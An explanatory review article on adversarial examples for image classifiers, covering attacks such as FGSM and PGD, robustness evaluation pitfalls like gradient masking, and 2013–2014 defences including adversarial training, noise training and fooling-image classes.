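# Defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training, autoencoders and generative models, and why the remedies of 2014 fell short

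## What adversarial examples are and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original class. The input is usually a photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and printed pictures that a leading image-recognition network classified correctly, each beside an altered copy that looks the same. The network labelled every copy an ostrich.

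Researchers began trying remedies almost at once. In 2013 and 2014 they trained networks on adversarial examples, cleaned inputs with autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) and penalised networks for reacting strongly to small changes. They also tested generative models (which learn how the data are distributed), averaged the predictions of several networks, and added a class for meaningless images. The apparent success of these remedies depended heavily on how hard the tester tried to break them.

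### The smallest change that fools a network

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A neural network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on a given input. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel and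 gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the attacker's calculation takes no more computation than a training step.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a search for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

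Here $\|r\|_2$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance over all $m$ pixel values, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they swapped the condition on the label for a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change $r$ small and reaching the label. For each $c$, an optimiser called L-BFGS searches for the best $r$, using the gradients of recent steps to estimate how the loss curves. An outer search then adjusts $c$ to find the smallest change that still produces the label. This procedure is exact for a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but network losses aren't convex, so a smaller adversarial change may exist than the one it finds.

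Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied: several small networks for handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. Random noise does far less damage. One digit network's accuracy fell to 0% on adversarial examples with changes averaging 0.063 per pixel, but it was still 51% with Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large, which makes the digits hardly readable.

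Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example for one network often fools another, a property called transfer. Larger changes transfer much more often, while an example changed just enough to fool one network often fails to fool another. They split a set of digit images into halves and trained networks on each. Minimum-size examples for one network raised the error of a differently shaped network, trained on the same half, to 26.2%. They raised the error of a network of the same shape, trained on the other half, to only 5.9%, compared with about 2% on unmodified images. Enlarging the same changes from roughly 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the two error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size gave under 3%.

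Attacks of this kind were also appearing outside image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Their attack follows the gradient in steps, and whenever a step goes beyond a set maximum distance from the original file, the attack moves back to the edge of the permitted region. A few years later, the same method became the standard test for image classifiers.

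### One big step or many small ones

L-BFGS is slow, because it runs a full optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave almost linearly and derived from this a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

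$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct class. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The attack can ignore the sizes of the entries because the limit is on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel. Under this limit, moving an unimportant pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move.

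A four-pixel image is enough to follow one step by hand. Let $x = (0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$, and let the classifier compute the score

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 1.2,$$

answering A if $s$ is positive and B otherwise. The score is 0.5, which the two-class version of softmax turns into a probability of 0.62 for A, the correct class. The loss is 0.47, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $(-0.76,\ 0.38,\ -1.13,\ 0.76)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM keeps the signs $(-,+,-,+)$ and produces $x' = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$. The score falls by $0.1 \times (2+1+3+2) = 0.8$ to $-0.3$, and the answer flips to B. There are sixteen ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1. Only two of them flip the answer, which is why random noise is such a poor attacker.

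Goodfellow and colleagues altered real digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A stronger network, of a type called maxout, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole length of the step, and in a real network the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, clipping each pixel back into the permitted range after every one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same idea as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints:

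$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest permitted image, which for the L∞ norm means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and the budget still at 0.1, the first pixel in the toy example goes from 0.6 to 0.56 and then to 0.52. The third step would take it to 0.48, which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to 0.5. Because the toy classifier is linear, PGD ends at the same image as FGSM. On a curved loss the two methods give different results, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

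Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step FGSM with attacks that take several small steps, using a photograph classifier and 50,000 images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets reduced it little further until $\varepsilon$ passed 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The attacks with small steps found finer changes and fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at budgets below 48. Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD's result depends on where it starts, by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it doesn't apply to a defence that makes the gradients unhelpful to an attacker.

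### Datasets and attackers

Most of the experiments use three public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 3,072 values per picture. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each collection is much harder to classify than the one before, even with no attacker. The undefended baseline networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly classified 99.3% of test images from MNIST, 95% from CIFAR-10 and 78.0% from ImageNet. Researchers call this percentage clean accuracy.

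The same perturbation budget affects some datasets more than others. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a person can still read a digit after every pixel has moved by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is about 0.031, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A budget of 0.5 makes no sense on any dataset, because it lets the attacker turn every image plain grey.

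A test must also specify what the attacker knows and wants, which security researchers call the threat model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can't see any of these and may only be able to send inputs and read the labels. This attacker can still exploit transfer by training a substitute model, making adversarial examples against it and sending them to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained each substitute using 800 queries to its target. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

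Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack needs only to cause a wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues required attacks to be targeted, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman poses little security risk.

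### Two yardsticks

There are two common ways to put a number on robustness. The first fixes the budget and asks how badly the model does within it. Carlini and colleagues write this as the average worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance. In practice researchers usually report the error rate under attack, or its complement, robust accuracy. The second yardstick fixes the outcome and asks how far the attacker had to go. It is the minimum distortion, averaged over a dataset:

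$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\Big].$$

Against the four-pixel classifier, the attacker fails at a budget of 0.05 per pixel and succeeds at 0.1, because the minimum distortion in the L∞ norm is 0.0625. In the L2 norm the minimum is 0.118, and the smallest successful change alters the important pixels more than the others.

Both formulas assume a perfect attacker, which real attacks only approximate. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. If PGD leaves a model with 50% robust accuracy, the true figure is at most 50%, and if L-BFGS finds an average distortion of 0.08, the true minimum is at most 0.08. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get.

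Early experiments mixed the two yardsticks, and their numbers look deceptively alike. Distortion figures from 2013 and 2014 are root-mean-square (RMS) averages per pixel,

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} = \frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

An MNIST image has $n = 784$ pixels, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times the RMS distortion. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) reported an average distortion of 0.084 for an ordinary MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which is an L2 distance of about 2.35. An FGSM step that changes every pixel by 0.25 has an L2 length of 7.0, about three times as far. Keeping pixels within the valid range shortens the step somewhat, since many MNIST pixels are already black and can't get darker. A remedy could therefore raise the minimum distortion by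 half and still leave the error at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ close to 100%.

The formula that Gu and Rigazio print for distortion almost certainly omits a square root by mistake. Read literally, it would make their figure of 0.084 equivalent to an RMS size of 0.29 and an L2 distance of 8.1. Changes that large would nearly be enough to turn one digit into another, since Carlini and colleagues give the typical L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit as just under 9. Szegedy and colleagues, whose procedure Gu and Rigazio followed, do take the root and got 0.058 for a network with layers of the same size. Gu and Rigazio also used a different activation function and a single constant $c$ for the whole dataset, where Szegedy and colleagues searched for one per image, so small differences in distortion between papers, such as that between 0.058 and 0.084, mean little.

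### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run existing adversarial examples, usually ones made for an undefended network, through the defended network and count the errors. This is called a static test. In an adaptive attack, the tester instead designs a new attack against the whole defended system.

A defence can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Each old adversarial example lies just across the old network's boundary. Retraining the network, or putting a cleaning stage in front of it, moves the boundary, so the old examples may now fall on the correct side even if the new boundary is no further from the original images. Suppose a defender replaces the toy classifier with one that computes $s = 3(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4) - 5$. The old adversarial example, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.4)$, now scores 0.4, the same as the original image, so the defence passes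 the static test. But the new classifier is easier to fool, because a fresh FGSM step flips its answer with any $\varepsilon$ above 0.033, compared with 0.0625 for the undefended classifier. Gu and Rigazio found the same problem in 2014. Their autoencoder cleaned up most of the old adversarial examples, but when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, they found new examples with smaller distortions.

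Some defences pass by making the gradient useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few fixed values before classifying, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. An attacker can also craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the defended one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a model hardened only against small changes ($\varepsilon = 0.15$) misclassified up to 71.25% of the adversarial examples crafted on a substitute, while hardening against larger changes ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) did stop that attack.

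Gradient masking leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should be impossible if the attack is working properly:

- a single-step attack beats a many-step one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients found none;
- a larger budget doesn't bring more successes;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

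Carlini and colleagues include similar checks in a longer checklist, along with doubling the number of attack steps to confirm that the results don't change. They warn that a worthless defence could pass every check. They also specifically advise against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, which is a problem for the work of 2014, when FGSM was the main fast attack available.

By 2020 the inventors of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, but an adaptive attack can be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and, using only well-known techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

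Many researchers settle for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still treats it as the popular benchmark. AutoAttack generates new examples against each model, which makes it far better than a static test, but it is not tailored to the defence being tested. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues describe a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts to suit each defence. They ran it on 24 defences. On 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. This is some evidence against the view that adaptive attacks are hard to automate, and it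 also means that robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack can be far too high.

Six kinds of evidence bear on the remedies of 2014, and they support different sorts of conclusion.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments, 2013–2014 | Whether a remedy changed the error rate or the minimum distortion under the attacks of the day | Stronger attacks may undo the result |
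| New attacks on published defences | That a defence fails, since one working attack is enough | An attack that fails doesn't prove the defence sound |
| Benchmarks and scaling studies | How defences rank under one set of attacks and one budget, and what more data or larger models buy | Other budgets and tailored attacks may change the picture |
| Retests with modern generative models | Whether the idea was wrong in 2014 or the models were too weak | Long or random computations are hard to attack well |
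| Theory | Why a remedy must fall short, given stated assumptions | Real data may not satisfy the assumptions |
| Studies beyond the benchmark | Whether robustness to small pixel changes carries over to other attacks and to systems in use | Conditions differ from study to study |

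## The first experiments with training on adversarial examples

The most direct remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training set, each with the label of the image it came from. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in the paper that named the phenomenon, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues made it fast enough for routine use. Both groups hoped to make networks harder to fool and also better at classifying ordinary images, but a gain in one is little evidence of a gain in the other.

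### A pool for every layer

By 2013 researchers were already training image classifiers on shifted and distorted copies of their training pictures. Szegedy and colleagues objected that such copies closely resemble one another and that the kinds of distortion stay the same throughout training, whatever the network has learned. They proposed searching near the training images for inputs that the current network gets wrong. Their proposal resembled hard-negative mining, an existing computer-vision method of collecting the examples a model handles badly and training again with more emphasis on them.

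The test used MNIST and a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training images. They also kept a separate pool for each layer. An adversarial example for a hidden layer is a slightly altered list of that layer's outputs, and it is used to train only the layers above.

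The test error fell below 1.2% in a network that also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network of the same size with weight decay alone gets 1.6% wrong, and one with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training, gets about 1.3% wrong. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, training on the pools of adversarial examples prevented about 40 errors compared with weight decay but only about 10 compared with dropout. An error rate of 1.2% on that many images has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, so the advantage over dropout could easily be luck.

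All these figures are errors on unmodified images, so they do not measure robustness. Szegedy and colleagues did not report how the retrained network performed under attack, although they had measured the minimum distortion of six other MNIST models. They also found that the method helped only when every layer had its own pool of adversarial examples, and that examples for the higher layers seemed far more useful than examples for the input. An attacker can change only the input, so training on input examples looks most like a defence, yet it apparently contributed least. They called the evidence preliminary and offered it in support of a hypothesis about accuracy on new images.

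### Training on one-step attacks

With FGSM in place of L-BFGS, Goodfellow and colleagues could build the attack into the training objective:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y)=\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big).$$

At each training step, the program makes an FGSM copy of every image in the batch. It then computes a weighted average of the losses on the originals and the copies, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Goodfellow and colleagues set the weighting $\alpha$ to 0.5, which counts originals and copies equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value.

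In the four-pixel example, the original image has a loss of 0.47 and the FGSM copy a loss of 0.85, so the mixed objective is 0.66. Training can lower it by raising the score of the original or by making the score less sensitive to the attack.

The copies depend on the current weights, so they must be remade at every step. A network trained on a fixed set could learn those particular points and, like the replacement for the toy classifier, remain easy to fool with new ones.

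Even when the adversarial examples are regenerated during training, the weight updates don't account for how the attack will change in response, because the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks without this problem, such as small rotations of the input and steps proportional to the gradient. Training on them improved accuracy much less, perhaps because those examples are easier to classify.

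#### Accuracy on clean images

The main experiments trained maxout networks with dropout on MNIST. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training reduced the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images.

The trained network still misclassified some of the adversarial examples in its own training set, so Goodfellow and colleagues made two changes. They enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600, and they changed the rule for ending training. Training in the original maxout experiment stopped when the error on held-out validation images had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. With adversarial training that error was almost flat, so they used the error on adversarial versions of the validation images to choose the number of passes. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images.

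Five runs with different random seeds gave four error rates of 0.77% and one of 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. The fairest comparison is with the same large network trained normally, which overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%. The adversarially trained networks made about 36 fewer errors per 10,000 images, though the new stopping rule may account for some of the improvement. The average was the best published result for networks that get no information about which pixels are neighbours, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

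The gain in accuracy on clean MNIST images is probably real, though small, and a follow-up supports it. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reached an error of 0.78% with an L2 version of the method and the original maxout design, and reduced the error of a convolutional maxout network from 0.45% to 0.39%.

#### Resistance to attack

The gain under attack was far larger. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network made a mistake after adversarial training, its average confidence was still 81.4%, down from 97.6%. A user therefore couldn't have caught the remaining mistakes by rejecting low-confidence answers.

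Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples made for the other. Examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. They took this as further evidence that the adversarially trained network was more robust.

The results also showed a warning sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beat a white-box one. Examples made for the old network fooled the trained network slightly more often than examples made for the trained network itself, 19.6% against 17.9%. The gap is about 170 test images, too many to put down to chance, and it means the old network's gradient was a better guide to the new network's weak points than the new network's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*,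 recognised this as an early hint of the weakness they then demonstrated in networks trained on one-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) still includes FGSM training in its comparisons, as a baseline known to suffer from "catastrophic overfitting".

The 40.9% figure is ambiguous for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step attacks on adversarially trained networks produce examples that even undefended networks classify easily. The trained network in 2014 may have been robust, or FGSM may have become bad at attacking it. We can't tell from the transfer figures which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

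The evidence for robustness comes entirely from the one-step attack used in training, at the same budget. A stronger attack was available and would have helped. Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2013 paper and could have run its L-BFGS search on the trained network, then compared the minimum distortion with the original network's. Mądry and colleagues did test with strong iterative attacks in 2017, on networks they had trained on PGD examples.

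The choice of dataset also made the method look better than it was. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, while only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can push a black pixel only to 0.3, and it rounds back to black. Only the 6% of pixels near the middle can be made to round the other way. An ordinary network with this rounding step had an error of at most 11.4% under a many-step attack at $\varepsilon=0.3$, without any adversarial training. Rounding also hides gradients, so a better attack may cause more errors, but it could still flip only those few pixels. A network that resists attacks on MNIST may have learned something close to rounding, which doesn't work on photographs.

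Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 87.15% of the FGSM examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but they gave no corresponding result for an adversarially trained one. Two years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still described adversarial training as a technique used mainly on small problems.

Goodfellow and colleagues made modest claims in the 2014 paper. In the abstract, they emphasised the lower test error on clean images. They described the trained network as "somewhat resistant" and concluded that they could "partially correct" the problem. They also suggested that the usual families of networks might be intrinsically flawed, because their nearly linear behaviour makes them easy both to train and to mislead.

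### Noise, weight decay, hidden layers and ensembles

Several control experiments tested whether something simpler would work as well. The table gives Goodfellow and colleagues' results for maxout networks on MNIST.

| Network | Error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Training on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Training with noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
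| Training with noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Average of twelve ordinary networks, attack on the whole group | 91.1% | not reported |
| Average of twelve ordinary networks, attack on one member | 87.9% | not reported |

Training with random noise was almost useless, even though noise of +ε or −ε changes every pixel by as much as FGSM does. For a linear score with $n$ weights of equal size $m$, FGSM changes every pixel so that it moves the score in the same direction, for a total shift of $\varepsilon m n$. With random signs, most of these effects cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, FGSM therefore moves the score 28 times as far as noise typically does, so a network trained with noise sees very few inputs as difficult as the ones an attacker will send. The control is convincing because it keeps the size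 of the change fixed and varies only the signs.

The comparison with weight decay is much weaker. For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, FGSM always lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the four-pixel example that is $0.1\times 8=0.8$. The loss on the adversarial copy is then

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^\top x+b)}\big).$$

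L1 weight decay penalises the same quantity, but adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss as a separate term, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes it too pessimistic. With a budget of 0.05, the toy classifier's score under attack is still positive, at 0.1. Multiplying all its weights and its constant by 50 raises that score to 5 and reduces the adversarial loss to 0.007, so adversarial training has almost nothing left to correct. The same change makes the weight-decay penalty 50 times as large, even though it doesn't move the boundary between the classes.

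In their experiment, L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too strong, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on the training images. Smaller coefficients let the network train normally but didn't improve accuracy. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, complained that this is one data point from one trial on a network of unstated depth, and that it is unclear whether adversarial training was used at the same time. The 5% figure is also a training error on clean images, which doesn't measure robustness.

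Galloway and colleagues revisited a simpler test from the 2014 paper, in which a linear classifier separates 3s from 7s and gets 99% of FGSM examples wrong at $\varepsilon=0.25$. They started the weights at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and applied L2 weight decay, which penalises squared weights. The error under attack fell to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Training from random weights with strong L1 weight decay gave a 43% error under attack and about the same error on clean images.

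These error rates are still terrible for a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. The linear classifier also differs from the deep network in the original control, so we can't tell from the retest what stronger or better-tuned weight decay would have done there. The retest does show that the 2014 paper dismissed weight decay on too little evidence. Galloway and colleagues also trained the linear classifier on FGSM examples, and it then classified about 71% of them correctly. This counts against the 2014 paper's claim that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial changes, although the same classifier fell to chance accuracy when an attacker turned a few well-chosen pixels white.

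Szegedy and colleagues got their best results from altering hidden layers, while Goodfellow and colleagues usually did better by altering only the input. The type of unit may explain the difference. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 network had sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. The output of a maxout unit has no upper limit, so the network can make its hidden values so large that a change of fixed size no longer matters. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altering the input worked about as well as altering the hidden layers in a network whose units level off. Rotating the hidden values still has an effect when those values are large, but it improved accuracy much less than altering the input did. Altering the last hidden layer caused underfitting, because the linear step that follows it lacks the capacity to correct the change.

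The ensemble experiment tested the idea that different networks make different errors, which would cancel in an average. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and found that the average of the twelve was no harder to fool than a single network. Adversarial examples made against just one member fooled the ensemble nearly as often as those made against all twelve. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all end up resembling the same linear classifier. To check this, they gave adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a simple linear one. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, too often for averaging to cancel the errors. However, the twelve networks shared one architecture and one training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more varied ensemble would be harder to fool.

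### A class for fooling images

An adversarial example is made from a real picture, so the defender knows its right label. Fooling images are unrecognisable to people, so none of the usual classes is right for them, yet a model assigns them to one with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images by artificial evolution. Their program changed an image at random and gave the result to a network. If the network was more confident that the new image belonged to some class than it had been for any earlier image, the program kept the new image as the best so far for that class.

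In the version Nguyen and colleagues used for the retraining tests, each image comes from a small mathematical network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its functions, such as sines and bell curves, give the images symmetrical and repeating patterns. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, which this method can produce, but got abstract patterns that an MNIST network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

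Nguyen and colleagues tested a defence that gave the network an extra class for images made to fool it. They trained a first network, evolved images that fooled it, and put them in the new class. They then trained a second network on the enlarged dataset and evolved new images against that network. This last step makes the experiment a better test of a defence than most from 2014, since each network faced images made specifically to fool it. Ideas similar to the extra class are much older. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) cites a 1993 paper on training handwritten-digit recognisers with "rubbish".

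The MNIST experiment began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each further round. By the fifteenth network, counting the original as the first, the extra class held about a quarter of the training images. This did not help, as the fifteenth network's median confidence in newly evolved images was still 99.15%. The median fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but stayed above 97% for all the others. The error on real digits remained around 0.9% throughout.

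On ImageNet, a single round of retraining greatly reduced the network's confidence in fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of these images as class 1,001, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, because a smaller share hadn't worked. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. By comparison, the original network's median confidence in real test photographs was 60.3%. The error on the original test photographs was 42.6% both before and after retraining.

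Their explanation is that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Digits, unlike photographs, look much like the image generator's output, because they are a few plain strokes on a uniform background. They supported this with 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures with the same kind of generator by choosing the ones they like. Most of these pictures resemble something, and the retrained network had seen none like them, but it still put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class.

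That result supports the explanation but weakens the defence. The network had learned to recognise the style of one generator, even in its recognisable pictures, and an attacker can use a different generator. Nguyen and colleagues had one that used the gradient instead of evolution. Starting from a nearly blank image, it could make the original ImageNet network 99.99% confident in mostly unrecognisable pictures. They did not report trying it on the retrained network. They also ran only one round of retraining on ImageNet, where training took about ten days. They concluded that retraining does not easily prevent fooling on MNIST, and only suspected that the ImageNet network was better protected.

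They also tried an ensemble, averaging the confidence of three ImageNet networks. Evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.1% for a single network, but the run was also shorter (4,000 generations instead of 5,000). The ensemble was somewhat more varied than the twelve maxout networks, although two of its three architectures were nearly the same.

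Later experiments make the ImageNet result look like the exception. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, with a special label for noise and fooling images. They kept evolving the fooling image during training to keep up with the changing weights. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new fooling image evolved from scratch scored about as well as real photographs do. They retrained for only one pass through ImageNet at a very low learning rate, so a longer run might have done better. *AdvFoolGen* (2020) reports the same problem with a trained image generator. Retraining didn't stop new images from fooling the network, and accuracy on the original images began to fall as more generated images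 were added to the training set.

### Training on plain noise

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that fooling a classifier didn't require evolutionary algorithms. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. An ordinary maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A simple linear classifier made errors on 59.8%, so the problem wasn't limited to deep networks.

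They attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of these models, whose scores become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved a version of this for networks made of linear pieces, which include most image classifiers. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $a$, it eventually stays within a single linear piece, where the score of class $k$ is $a\,(v_k^\top x)+c_k$ for fixed $v_k$ and $c_k$. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows in proportion to $a$, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range.

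A radial-basis-function (RBF) network behaves differently, because its units respond only near particular points. The one Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no errors on the noise. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, so its low confidence could serve as a warning. They failed to reproduce this behaviour in deeper networks, because every version nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error on its own training images.

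They then trained a maxout network on the noise itself. It made no errors on Gaussian noise and classified real digits as well as before, but a single FGSM step applied to a noise sample fooled it again. Training on noise also did not significantly improve performance on clean test images, whereas training on adversarial examples did.

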